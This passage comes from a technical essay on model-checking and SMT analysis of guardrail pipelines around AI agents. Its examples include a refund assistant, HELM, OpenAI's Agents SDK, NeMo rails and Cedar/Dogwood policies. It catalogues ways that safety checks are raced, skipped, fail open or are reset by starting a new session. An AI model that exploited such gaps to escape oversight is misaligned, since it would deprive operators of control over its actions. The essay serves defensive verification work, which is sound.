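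The fourth property fails as it stands because, as in the earlier toy program, a wait may last forever. Here that can happen in state 1, 7, 7R, 8 or 8R. A timeout again fixes this. When a check runs out of time, the pipeline records an error and goes to state 4 or 11 (or 11R). When the language model runs out of time, the pipeline can use a stock apology as the draft and go to state 8 or 8R. The model of the pipeline doesn't need a clock for this. It only needs to assume that every wait ends, which now depends on the shop's own timers.

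Busard and colleagues made a similar assumption about their simulated trains. They added "fairness constraints", which restrict the analysis to runs in which a train waiting at a green signal eventually moves. None of their properties was a liveness property, so they could drop the constraints to speed up the check. The first three properties of the refund assistant don't depend on the timers either. If a timer fails, the customer may wait forever, but no unchecked reply goes out.

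The table also includes two states the shop may not have thought of, 13R and 14R, in which the refund has run but the customer has received a refusal. These states violate none of the four properties, since the refund ran before the output check had a reply to read, but the customer may well ask for the money again. If the shop adds the property G ¬(refunded ∧ refused), the checker will report a violation. The shop can then decide whether to reword the refusal or hold the refund until the reply has passed the output check.

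### One changed transition

Suppose a developer notices that customers are waiting too long to hear that their refund has gone through. The developer adds a shortcut: once the refund has run, the pipeline sends the draft as soon as it is ready. In the model, the step from 7R no longer leads to 8R but to a new state, 15R, where the output verdict is *none* and the reply is *delivered*. The second property now fails, and the checker prints this counterexample:

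| Step | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | the customer's message arrives |
| 1 | 2 | the input check allows it |
| 2 | 7 | the language model starts work |
| 3 | 7R | the refund runs |
| 4 | 15R | the reply goes out with no output verdict |

Ordinary tests could miss this fault. Conversations without a refund still go through the output check, so tests of the check that use those conversations pass. A test of a refund with a harmless reply also passes, because the reply is supposed to go out. The fault would show only in a test where the refund runs and the language model also drafts something unacceptable, such as another customer's address, and a tester can't easily make the model do that. The other three properties still hold, so the checker would not have revealed the fault to a shop that had written down only those.

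### A published model: HELM

Some developers have published such models for real products. HELM, from Mindburn Labs, is an open-source program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and decides whether each may run. Its developers modelled this decision in TLA+, a specification language, and on 29 April 2026 checked the model with TLC, a model checker that visits states one by one.

A tool call must pass six gates: freeze, context, identity, egress, threat and delegation. Each gate is in one of four states, PASS, DENY, ERROR or PENDING, which correspond to the four verdicts of the refund assistant. The pipeline's own verdict is PENDING, ALLOW or DENY. Another variable records whether the organisation has frozen all actions, and a counter limits each run to three actions. Gates can pass, deny or fail, and a freeze can begin. The pipeline can return ALLOW only when every gate has passed, and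 it resets for the next action.

TLC checked four invariants:

- **FailClosed:** if any gate is at ERROR, the verdict is not ALLOW.
- **DefaultDeny:** if any gate is at PENDING, the verdict is not ALLOW.
- **AllowRequiresUnanimity:** if the verdict is ALLOW, every gate is at PASS.
- **FreezeOverride:** during a freeze, the verdict is not ALLOW.

The search found no violation. It generated 171,825 states, 32,775 of them distinct, and reached a depth of 14 before running out of new ones. Six gates with four states each can combine in 4,096 ways. Doubling that for the freeze and multiplying by four for a counter that runs from 0 to 3 gives 32,768, so these variables probably account for nearly all of the distinct states. The limit of three actions probably doesn't hide any violation of these invariants, because a fourth action would repeat the earlier ones because of the reset.

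The result is weaker than it appears from the numbers. AllowRequiresUnanimity implies the two invariants before it, since a gate at PASS is at neither ERROR nor PENDING. It is also nearly the same as the rule that the pipeline may return ALLOW only when every gate has passed. It could fail only if something changed after the verdict, for example if a gate went from PASS to ERROR while the verdict stayed at ALLOW, and ruling that out is only slightly useful. FreezeOverride is more interesting, since a freeze might begin just after an ALLOW. But by then a real pipeline may already have sent the tool call, and the model as Mindburn Labs describes it has no variable for whether the action ran.

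The first two properties of the refund assistant have the same weakness. In the original design, "no delivery without an *allow*" does little more than restate the Deliver rule. It became useful when the developer added a second way to deliver a reply, because the property applies to every route and the rule applies to only one. By contrast, no rule in an interlocking mentions collisions, so a proof that two trains never collide has to combine many rules with the way trains move. A property of a pipeline is more informative when it concerns an effect that several rules can produce.

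One way to show that a property is not trivially true is to add a bug to the model on purpose and check that the property fails. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes a set of TLA+ models for an agent system, many of which come in pairs. One pair tests the claim that an approval to run a command works only once. TLC should find no violation in the first model and must find one in the second, which contains a realistic bug.

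Mindburn Labs is frank about what its check leaves unproved:

- that the production code, written in Go, is correct;
- that the schemas of the connectors to outside tools are correct;
- that the signatures on HELM's records are cryptographically sound;
- that the threat gate recognises threats well;
- that the people who write the policies make no mistakes;
- that the pipeline always makes progress, without a limit on the number of actions;
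- that the result covers every combination of customers, identities, policies and delegated agents.

The model also leaves out timing, concurrency, storage failures and distributed caches. Whether a freeze arrives between the verdict and the tool call depends on timing, so even the most interesting of the four invariants applies only partly to the real system.

### Where the match with an interlocking holds

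Guardrail pipelines and railway interlockings both have discrete states, but the pipeline has far fewer. HELM's model has nine variables, while the British interlockings that Iliasov and colleagues verified had on average 1,500 to 2,500 yes-or-no variables and another 100 to 200 integers.

There are also few rules. *LEANGUARD* covers customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company with 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines, whereas three of the British projects each had between 4,462 and 112,560 possible updates. Size should therefore not be the obstacle it was for NuSMV at larger stations, at least while the checks run one after another.

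Railway interlockings and guardrail pipelines both command an effect at a definite moment, which is the most useful similarity between them. An interlocking moves the points or turns a signal green, and a pipeline sends a tool call or a reply. Until then, the software can still abandon the action. An engineer can attach the safety properties to the command itself, without having to define what counts as a harmful conversation.

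### Where it strains

An interlocking stores a fixed number of facts, such as which locks are on, but a conversation can grow without limit, and a rule may refer to any part of it. In tests on simulated customer service tasks, *LEANGUARD* stopped 1,702 tool calls. In 411 of them, an earlier event was missing or out of order, such as when an agent tried to cancel a flight before looking up its details.

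A model can handle such rules without storing the conversation. For "the customer has confirmed this refund", it needs only one yes-or-no variable per order, but the number of orders has no fixed limit. The engineer can check two or three orders and argue that more would behave the same way, or use a tool that handles any number, as the Italian team did for routes and tracks. The refund assistant avoids the problem only because its model covers a single message. If the customer writes again, the model restarts at state 1, and the assistant could refund the same order twice without violating any of the four properties.

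Pipelines also change more easily than railways. The signalling principles behind an interlocking change over time and, as Iliasov and colleagues note, vary between regions, but a developer can change a guardrail rule by editing a file, and a supplier can change it in an update. A model written by hand therefore soon becomes outdated. Two weeks after the TLC run, Mindburn Labs released version 0.5.0 of its software. Its *HELM AI Kernel* lists a third decision in that version, ESCALATE, which stops the action and asks for more information or a person's approval. The TLA+ model has no such verdict. One could treat it as PENDING, but the approval that ends the wait would need its own rules. Mindburn Labs recommends rerunning the check after every edit to the pipeline, which takes little computation with so few states but helps only if someone updates the model too.

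The signalling standard is the hardest thing to replace, because nothing comparable exists for guardrails. Several authors have proposed lists of properties, but the lists are rather different. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires a system that authorises tool calls to always give the same decision for the same inputs, reach a decision in every valid case, fail closed, be impossible to bypass and sign a record of each decision. The first requirement excludes learned models from the decision, so the refund assistant could meet it only if its learned models' verdicts count as inputs.

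*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes 30 properties in temporal logic, 16 for the agent that deals with the user and 14 for the tasks it delegates. One of them, that every prompt eventually gets a response, is close to the assistant's fourth property. Most of the others concern planning and delegation, such as the requirement that a sub-task start only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. A shop could use properties from both lists, but neither specifies when a refund is allowed.

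Modeling a refund pipeline would have to start from its own refund policy. The policies in *LEANGUARD* began as ordinary English instructions for agents. A language model drafted the formal rules, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They kept only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two of the finished rules are stricter than the original text. If the researchers had left out a requirement by mistake, the proofs would not have revealed it.

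## Can the check find aborts that come too late or never come?

A missed abort is a mistake of order: the pipeline acts before it has the verdict that should decide whether it may act. The property that forbids this is

> (¬effect) W allow

where W means "until, or forever". No effect happens before the check allows it, and if the check never allows it, the effect never happens. In the refund assistant a verdict never changes once it has arrived, so the formula amounts to the assistant's first property, G (refunded ⇒ input = allow). A model checker can test that one state at a time.

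Real pipelines break this property in several ways, and some of them are default settings.

### Races between the check and the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents that call tools and hand work to one another. By default, its input guardrails run alongside the agent, not before it. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the agent may therefore have used tokens or run tools by the time a check triggers its tripwire. In that case, the abort happens as designed but too late to prevent that token use or those tool calls.

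In March 2025, the developer rach (2025) pointed out in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that version 0.0.7 ran the guardrail and the agent's first step at the same time. If the guardrail forbids deleting files and the agent has access to the file system, the agent may delete a file before the tripwire fires. The developer submitted a change that made the agent wait. A maintainer closed it three days later because the behaviour was intended and documented, and suggested that anyone who needed the check to finish first could run it in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer said that running both together reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress if the check passes.

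*Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, a later bug report by adeelmc, describes a fault in version 0.1.0. The SDK raised the right exception, but OpenAI's traces showed tools still running afterwards. This could be the same race, if the calls had started before the block. It could also be a second fault, in which the agent starts new calls after the block, violating the assistant's third property (after a block, nothing further happens except the refusal). Both are plausible, because in Python an exception in one asynchronous task does not necessarily cancel other tasks running at the same time.

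The SDK later gained an option, `run_in_parallel`, which RVV-karma documented for version 0.5. Setting it to false makes the agent wait for the check. The check still runs in parallel by default, although OpenAI turns this off in its current guide's examples and recommends doing so when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

### The refund assistant with a parallel check

To reproduce the race, the shop changes the Start rule so that the language model may start while the input verdict is still *none*. A block or an error from the input check stops the model, and the pipeline delivers a reply only when both checks have allowed it. The number of reachable states rises from 22 to 76, and the first property fails in 27 of them. One run looks like this:

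| Step | What happens | Input verdict | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | the customer's message arrives | none | no |
| 1 | the language model starts work | none | no |
| 2 | the refund runs | none | yes |
| 3 | the input check blocks the message | block | yes |
| 4 | the pipeline refuses to reply | block | yes |

The shortest counterexample ends at step 2, where the refund has run without an *allow*. Steps 3 and 4 show the harm, which is that the customer gets both a refusal and the money. Reordering steps 2 and 3 would give a harmless run, which a tester would see whenever the check is faster than the tool call.

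If the developer also forgets to stop the model after a block, the checker finds a second counterexample, which violates the third property. In it, the model starts, the check blocks, and then the refund runs. Cancelling the agent's remaining work fixes this, but the first counterexample needs a different repair because cancelling can't undo a refund that has already run.

Making the whole agent wait fixes both problems, but the shop can also let the model start early and make only the Refund rule wait for an *allow*. The second option removes exactly the 27 bad states and leaves 49. The language model can read the message and begin its draft during the check, so the shop keeps most of the time saved by starting early. The pipeline pauses only if the model requests a refund, or finishes, before the check returns a result.

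### Text that goes out before the check

In NeMo, text can reach the customer before it is checked even without a race. A streaming pipeline sends the reply while the model is still writing it, so the output rails have to check it in pieces. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that they run each time 200 new tokens (roughly 150 English words) have accumulated. The `stream_first` setting determines whether the customer receives those words before or after the check, and the default is before. If the rails then block the text, NeMo sends an error and ends the stream, but the customer already has the words.

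The property is that no chunk goes out until the output check has allowed that chunk:

> G (chunk_sent ⇒ chunk_verdict = allow)

In the two-step counterexample, the buffer fills and then the chunk goes out. This happens with every chunk, so a single test with an unacceptable reply would also reveal it. Here a model checker mostly helps a developer who has not realised what the default means.

NVIDIA's post *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges that objectionable text may already have reached the user, and leaves the calling software to deal with it. A chat window could delete the text, which might be enough for an insult but not for another customer's address. The post also claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial replies, but this is true only with `stream_first` off, and the post's example turns it on.

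Even with the setting off, the customer can receive the start of a violation before the rails block the rest. To catch violations that span two chunks, the rails check the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk again, together with the new ones. If the first half of a sentence passes but the whole sentence does not, the rails block the second chunk, but the customer has already received the first half. The property above still holds, because each chunk went out only after its own *allow*. A pipeline that streams can't satisfy the stricter property that no part of a reply goes out until the check has allowed the whole reply.

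NeMo does require the check to come before the text is sent when an output rail rewrites text, for instance to mask names. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* explains that NeMo rejects a configuration that combines such a rail with streaming unless `stream_first` is off and the overlap is zero, because it can't rewrite text it has already sent. It can't block text it has already sent either, but it allows a blocking rail with `stream_first` on.

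### Broken checks that count as passes

OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from the Agents SDK but works with it, still failed open by default in February 2026, according to OpenAI. In the refund assistant, this means that the Start rule accepts an *error* as well as an *allow*. The shortest counterexample to the first property then has three steps:

1. The input check returns an error.
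2. The language model starts.
3. The refund runs.

No race is involved, so making the agent wait for the check would not help.

The checker finds this only if the model represents *error* and *allow* as separate results. The tripwire has only two values, and it stays unraised when the check breaks. An engineer who models the tripwire instead of the check would therefore record a broken check as *allow* and get a proof that no refund runs without an *allow*. The proof would be correct for the model but useless to the shop, because a refund could still run after a broken check. In the TypeScript version of OpenAI's library, each result has a separate field that records whether the check failed to run, and this field is the one to model.

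The line of code that reads the classifier's answer can cause the same problem. In OpenAI's maths homework guardrail, this line should raise the tripwire when the small model returns *true*, but in the first TypeScript example, as published, it does so when the model returns *false*. That guardrail would let homework through and block everything else, although according to the example's comments a homework question should trip it. The condition is correct in OpenAI's other guide. If the small model returns nothing, neither TypeScript version raises the tripwire, so the check also fails open. The Python version would raise an exception instead.

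A model that lets each check return any verdict would miss these mistakes, because it starts after the line that contains them. The engineer can include that line in the model and let the classifier's raw answer be *yes*, *no* or *missing*. The checker then finds both mistakes in a few steps.

### Checks that never run

In the Agents SDK, a check may also never run. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final reply. Tool guardrails cover the functions that developers define, but not the tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. Some of these exceptions are serious, since a shell command can delete files. By May 2026 OpenAI had also said that handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, skip tool guardrails.

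Suppose the shop splits its assistant into a reception agent and a refunds agent, and gives the refunds agent an input guardrail that looks for fraud. This seems sensible, but the refunds agent is never first in the chain, so the fraud check never runs. The property is G (refunded ⇒ fraud = allow), and the counterexample is an ordinary conversation:

1. The reception agent's check allows the message.
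2. The reception agent hands the conversation over.
3. The refund runs, with the fraud verdict still at *none*.

OpenAI advises developers to put the validation next to the tool that has the side effect. A check there covers every route to the refund, including routes added later.

A model checker can find this gap only if the engineer has modelled where the SDK runs each check, rather than where the developer put it. If the engineer shares the developer's misunderstanding, the model will contain a fraud check that always runs, and the property will hold. It is safer for the framework to reject a configuration it can't carry out. NeMo now does this in one case. If a configuration has checks on individual tools and the newer engine can't run it, NVIDIA says that NeMo raises an error rather than falling back to the older engine, which would skip those checks.

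A fault can also span more than one message. OpenAI warns developers not to add a customer's message to the conversation history before the guardrails have passed it. Otherwise a blocked message stays in the history, and the language model receives it with every later message. The refund model covers only a single message, so checking it would not reveal this fault. It would need another variable, for whether the history contains a blocked message, and a rule for starting the next turn. The counterexample would then be a blocked message followed by a harmless one.

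NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* explains that a model's reasoning text bypasses the output rails in both of NeMo's engines. The newer engine, IORails, puts this reasoning before the answer in the same message when it uses its simplest response format. Software that displays the whole message therefore shows the customer reasoning that no output rail has checked.

Microsoft's Agent Framework provides an example of a verdict that never arrived. Developers build a workflow from steps that send each other messages, and each step accepts only certain message types. In October 2025 joslat contributed a sample moderation pipeline with a jailbreak detector, which looks for attempts to talk a model out of its rules. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about this sample and explains that one step sent a "JailbreakDecision" message,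 a type that no later step accepted.

The effect of such a fault depends on the rest of the workflow. If the workflow holds the reply until the decision arrives, it stalls and the customer gets neither a reply nor a refusal, which violates the refund assistant's fourth property. If the reply can reach the customer by another path, it goes out unchecked, which violates the second. Microsoft says that the framework checks for compatible message types when it builds a workflow. Judging by the title of the bug report, the framework dropped the connection after finding the mismatch.

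### Speculative generation

A check can run in parallel without a missed abort if the pipeline holds back every effect until the verdict arrives. IORails has an experimental mode that works this way. As NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes it, the engine starts the input rails and the main language model together, but returns nothing until the input rails have answered and the output rails have run. The page covers an *allow* and a *block*. NVIDIA describes elsewhere what the engine does when a check breaks. Assuming that this also applies during a race, there are seven cases:

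| Finishes first | Input verdict | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| check | allow | waits for the model, then runs the output rails |
| check | block | cancels the model's work and refuses |
| model | allow | runs the output rails |
| model | block | discards the draft and refuses |
| either | ordinary error | treats it as a block and returns an error message |
| either | error with an HTTP status from the provider | passes the error to the calling software |
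| model | none | keeps waiting |

In every row, a reply is delivered only with an *allow*, so G (delivered ⇒ input = allow) holds even when the check breaks. In the last row the customer may wait forever, which a timeout would fix. The second-to-last row is safe only if the calling software doesn't retry the language model without the guardrails after the error.

The guarantee holds only if generation has no side effects. IORails meets this condition because it leaves tool calls to the calling software and, according to NVIDIA, runs no custom actions. A discarded draft then wastes only tokens. But if the model's hosting company ran tools on its own servers during generation, those tools could take effect before the verdict, as in OpenAI's parallel mode.

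Sending the message to the language model can be an effect too. NeMo turns speculative generation off when an input rail rewrites messages, because the model would otherwise receive the text before the rail masked it. NVIDIA lists no such exception for rails that detect personal data and block the message. Suppose the shop uses such a rail to keep customers' card numbers away from an outside provider. In speculative mode, the provider receives the number at the first step, and a later block can't take it back. Checking the property G (sent_to_model ⇒ input = allow) reveals this leak, but checking only the property about delivered replies does not.

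The mode covers only replies that the engine returns whole. For a streamed reply, IORails logs a warning and runs the input rails first. This makes the input side safe, but if `stream_first` is on, the customer receives each chunk before the output rails have checked it.

### Flagging only the harmful races

The case for running checks in parallel is that most messages are harmless. If the check takes *c* seconds and the language model takes *g*, running them in sequence takes *c* + *g*, but running them together takes only the longer of the two. NVIDIA's example assumes that 2 percent of requests are unsafe, so out of 1,000 customers, 980 would get a faster answer and the pipeline would throw away at most 20 drafts. Streaming has a similar justification, since people mind waiting less once text starts to appear.

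These are good reasons when the early work has no consequences. They are weaker for the Agents SDK, because its agents can call tools. A parallel default suits an agent that only answers questions, but a developer who later adds a refund tool has to remember to change that setting.

The property should therefore name the effects that matter and say nothing about the rest. For the refund assistant, the shop might consider three versions:

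> A. G (started ⇒ input = allow)
> B. G (refunded ⇒ input = allow)
> C. G ¬(refunded ∧ input = block)

Here, *started* means the language model has begun work. Version A flags every parallel check, including one where the worst possible result is a wasted draft. Version B, the assistant's original first property, flags a parallel check only if the refund can run before the verdict.

Version C is narrower still, because it is violated only when the check returns a block. With unconstrained verdicts, it detects every race that B detects. If the refund can run while the check is still working, the checker will consider a run in which the check then returns a block. However, C misses a refund after an error and a refund whose check never ran, both of which B catches, because neither involves a block. The toy program's formula, "no blocked reply has gone out", has the same weakness.

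The shop still has to decide which effects to list. Looking up an order is usually harmless, but a web search may send the customer's words to another company. Token use belongs on the list if an attacker could run up a large bill with messages that the check would have blocked.

The assistant's third property, "After a block, nothing further happens except the refusal", needs similar care once tools have their own checks. When such a check flags a call, OpenAI's Guardrails library by default rejects only that call and lets the agent continue, so that it can explain the problem to the customer. The property would report a violation here, although the forbidden call never ran. For tool calls, the shop could instead require that no call runs without an *allow* for that particular call.

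## Can it find rules that conflict?

So far the refund assistant has had one check in front of each effect. A real shop would also have rules about which refunds to give, probably written by different people at different times, and some of them may not fit together. Engineers use the word "conflict" for at least four different faults:

- Two rules clash if they give opposite decisions on the same request. For example, one rule permits refunds to gold customers, another forbids refunds on orders older than 90 days, and a gold customer asks on day 100.
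- A rule is pointless if other rules already settle every request it covers. Permitting refunds below $100 adds nothing if another rule permits all refunds below $500.
- A rule may have a condition that no request can meet, or one that every request meets, so that it never applies or always does.
- The outcome may depend on the order in which the rules run. If one check masks card numbers and another blocks messages that contain them, a message with a card number passes only if the masking comes first.

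Finding order dependence requires a model of the pipeline because it involves several steps. The other faults concern a single request, and a simpler method can find them.

### Rules as formulas

A rule's condition is a formula about the fields of a request, such as the customer's tier and the amount. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver either finds such values or proves that none exist. It can reason about numbers, text and sets without trying values one by one. For example, it can deduce from the inequalities alone that no amount is both below 100 and at least 500.

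With A and B as the conditions of two rules, the solver can look for each fault with a short question:

| Fault | Formula | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A permits and B forbids the same request | A ∧ B | satisfiable |
| B makes A pointless | A ∧ ¬B | unsatisfiable |
| A never applies | A | unsatisfiable |
| A always applies | ¬A | unsatisfiable |

In the second row, B either gives the same decision as A or takes precedence over it.

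Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its open-source policy language, Cedar, to make such questions answerable. AgentCore Policy, which uses Cedar, became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against the customer's rules. In an AWS example, an agent asks for a $450 refund, and the gateway turns the call into a Cedar request that lists the user, tool, gateway, order number and amount.

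Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does:

> allow = (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …)

If no rule matches, the first bracket is false and Cedar denies the request, which is called default deny. If any forbid rule matches, Cedar denies the request even if permit rules also match. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because "or" gives the same result in any order.

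### Two refund rules, step by step

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of two refund rules that conflict. In simplified notation they are:

```
permit refund when tier is Gold and amount < 100
forbid refund when tier is Gold or Platinum, and amount < 500
```

To analyse them, the tool first writes each condition as a formula:

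> P = (tier = Gold) ∧ (amount < 100)
> F = (tier = Gold ∨ tier = Platinum) ∧ (amount < 500)

It can then check whether the rules conflict, which they do if P ∧ F is satisfiable. A gold customer and an amount of $50, for example, satisfy it. Cedar resolves this conflict by denying the refund.

The permit rule has an effect only if some request satisfies P but not F. For a request not to satisfy F, the customer must be neither gold nor platinum, or the amount must be at least $500. P rules out both, because it requires a gold customer and an amount below $100. P ∧ ¬F is therefore unsatisfiable, and the permit rule has no effect. No rule permits larger refunds, so a gold customer can't get a refund of any size.

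One test with a gold customer would have revealed this fault. Mistakes in edits can be harder to spot. In another of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter. With *q* for the quantity and L for "includes a limited-edition product", the two versions are:

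> Old = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬L
> New = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The solver looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one does not (New ∧ ¬Old). Any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items qualifies, and AWS gives an order of 73 as an example. The solver then looks for a request that only the old version allows (Old ∧ ¬New) and finds none. The new version is therefore more permissive, since it narrows an exception to the rule and so allows more requests.

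An edit can also block access that should be allowed. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which presents the open-source version of the analyser, gives the example of a photo-sharing service with a rule that lets people see their own photos and everyone's public ones. A developer splits the rule into three for readability, and one of the new rules forbids access to private photos. Comparing the two versions shows that the new one is less permissive, because the forbid rule also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos. Replacing the forbid rule with an exception in the rule for public photos makes the two versions equivalent. A tester would have found the mistake only by checking whether an owner could see their own private photo.

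### The proofs behind the analyser

A mistake in the analyser's translation from rules to formulas could hide a conflict. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes how AWS rules out such mistakes with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each analysis has two theorems. Soundness means that if the analyser reports, for example, that a set of rules denies every request, the rules do deny every request. Completeness means that if the analyser reports an exception, the rules would allow the request it shows.

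Cedar's analyser is complete, which is unusual. Unlike SafeCap, it raises no false alarms about what the rules allow, although the example request it gives may be one that no customer would make.

AWS could prove this because it kept the language small. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes a design balanced to allow a sound and complete translation into logic. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. Even so, the proofs took 505 hours and nearly 22,000 lines for a program of about 2,200 lines. Writing them exposed subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. Once the common parts were finished, Torlak wrote five analyses and proved them correct in one working day.

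According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. Ignoring a permit rule can only lead to a denial, but ignoring a forbid rule can let through a request that the rule would have blocked. Cedar prevents many errors by checking rules in advance against a description of the tools, but errors such as arithmetic overflow can still occur at run time. The analyser therefore treats an error as a separate result, neither true nor false.

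AWS claims that the results exactly match how the rules will behave in production, but Torlak, who also works at AWS, supports a slightly weaker claim. The theorems assume that the SMT solver is correct and that the stored data about users and resources has no missing entries. The production service also runs a version in another language, Rust. AWS compares it with the proved version every day on random inputs, which is good evidence that the two agree but not a proof.

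Torlak also ran the analyses on eight example applications (57 rules in all) and found possible mistakes in three of them. Some rules had no effect because of other rules, and some were redundant. The solver typically took less than 40 milliseconds per question. But Cedar's developers wrote these applications as examples, so the result is weak evidence of how often real rules conflict.

### What precedence leaves open

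In Cedar, a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so every clash has a definite outcome, but it may not be the intended one. In the refund example, whoever wrote the forbid rule may have meant "above $500" and typed the wrong sign. Or the shop may have stopped giving refunds to gold customers and left the old permit rule in place. Cedar denies the refund in both cases, which is wrong in the first and right in the second.

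An analyser can't just report every clash, because people also use clashes to write exceptions. In another pair of AWS's rules, one permits refunds below $500 and the other forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. They clash over a $200 refund on day 100, as the shop intended. Cedar Analysis therefore reports a permit rule only when a forbid rule cancels all of it.

This definition misses some odd results. Suppose the permit rule for gold customers covered refunds below $600 instead of $100. The forbid rule would still block everything below $500, so gold customers could get refunds of $500 to $599 but no smaller ones. That is almost certainly a mistake, but this check would not report it because the permit rule still has some effect.

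The shop can catch the mistake by writing down what it expects. One of Torlak's five analyses tests whether one set of rules allows everything that another allows. The shop could write a separate rule that permits gold customers' refunds below $100, then test whether its real rules allow all of those refunds. They don't, so the solver would return a counterexample, such as a $50 refund. Signalling principles serve the same purpose when engineers check a railway interlocking.

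AWS also offers a tool that translates English instructions into rules and uses the analyser to find errors in the translation. AWS says this feedback makes the rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that validation doesn't confirm that a rule means what its author intended, and advises people to compare each rule with the sentence it came from.

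Developers can also tell AgentCore to accept a rule regardless of what the analyser finds. Jinno (2026) did this in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* for a rule that permits everything. An analyser that looks for overly permissive rules should flag that rule, but it was reasonable there because a separate forbid rule blocked the harmful requests.

### Checks that change the message

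The order of Cedar rules doesn't matter, but the tradeoff is that an AgentCore rule can permit or deny a tool call but can't alter it, so the shop would have to mask a card number somewhere else in the pipeline.

The order of NeMo's input rails can affect whether a message passes, because one rail can rewrite the text that the next one reads. If the rails only return verdicts on the same message, their order can't change whether it passes, because all of them must allow it. Running the rails in parallel adds a race condition. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that rails that change the input can then produce wrong results, which may differ from those of a sequential run.

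For example, suppose one check masks phone numbers and another masks card numbers. Each reads the message, prepares its own version and saves it over the old one:

| Step | What happens | Still visible in the message |
|---|---|---|
| start | the customer's message arrives | phone and card numbers |
| 1 | the phone check reads the message | phone and card numbers |
| 2 | the card check reads the message | phone and card numbers |
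| 3 | the phone check saves its version | card number |
| 4 | the card check saves its version | phone number |

Both checks work correctly, but the second save overwrites the first, so the language model receives the phone number. These four steps can happen in six orders, and both numbers are masked only in the two orders where one check finishes before the other starts. An SMT solver that looks at one rule at a time would miss this fault, but a model checker would find it if the model had separate steps for reading and saving and the property required both numbers to be masked before the message goes to the language model.

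NVIDIA recommends running such checks in sequence. This removes the race, but the order may still matter, as it does for the check that masks card numbers and the one that blocks them. An engineer can find these cases by modelling both orders and looking for a message that passes in only one. The shop then has to choose an order.

### Rules that depend on history

Suppose the shop wants to give refunds above $500 only after a supervisor has approved them. Cedar can't express this rule because its decision depends only on the current request, and a request for a $600 refund is the same before and after the approval. The shop could add an "approved" field to the request, but then other software has to set that field correctly, and the analyser doesn't check that software.

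In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with rules that can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. AWS's version of the approval rule forbids any refund above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the last 30 minutes. The rule compares the charge numbers so that an approval for one charge doesn't authorise a refund of another.

Dogwood's main drawback is that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions about the past, which InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives as the reason AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood also needs a log of events with reliable timestamps, and decisions may take longer as the log grows. In AgentCore, the history covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* therefore warns that a caller can reset a limit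 by starting a new session.

Rules about history are also easier to get wrong. InfoQ describes an example from AWS, in which a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule counts only completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has completed yet. Counting requested transfers instead would block the third.

One of the examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* appears to have the same weakness. The rule is supposed to make each approval valid for one transfer, and it permits a transfer if none has *completed* since the last approval. That allows the following run:

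1. The approval completes.
2. The agent requests a transfer, and the rule permits it.
3. The agent requests another before the first has completed, and the rule permits that too.
4. Both transfers go through on one approval.

The rule works when transfers come one after another, which is the only case AWS shows. Checking the history for requested transfers instead wouldn't fix the race, because the history includes the request being checked, which would then block itself. AWS warns of this problem in another example, where the wrong choice would forbid transfers permanently. Recording each permitted call before the tool runs, as *LEANGUARD* does, avoids the race.

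Rules that depend on history can also conflict in a new way, when each permits an action only after the action that the other controls. One of AWS's examples permits a balance lookup only after a transfer, and another permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has already looked up. Each works by itself because AWS pairs it with a rule that permits the earlier step unconditionally. A developer who combined the two without those extra rules would have an agent that could never do either. With the extra rules, both conditions would have no effect, since one matching permit rule is enough to allow an action.

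A model checker can find these faults if the model includes the relevant history. For the approval rule, each charge needs a variable with the values *none*, *valid* and *used*, and each refund needs separate steps for its request and its completion. The 30-minute limit doesn't require a clock because the model can let a valid approval expire at any step, which covers every possible timing. But *n* charges with three values each have 3ⁿ combinations, and a running total in dollars adds far more. Some tools instead compile such rules into automata, and others express them in Lean. With several agents, a rule may need more than a complete list of messages. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that records which events led to which, so that a rule can follow information from one agent to another.

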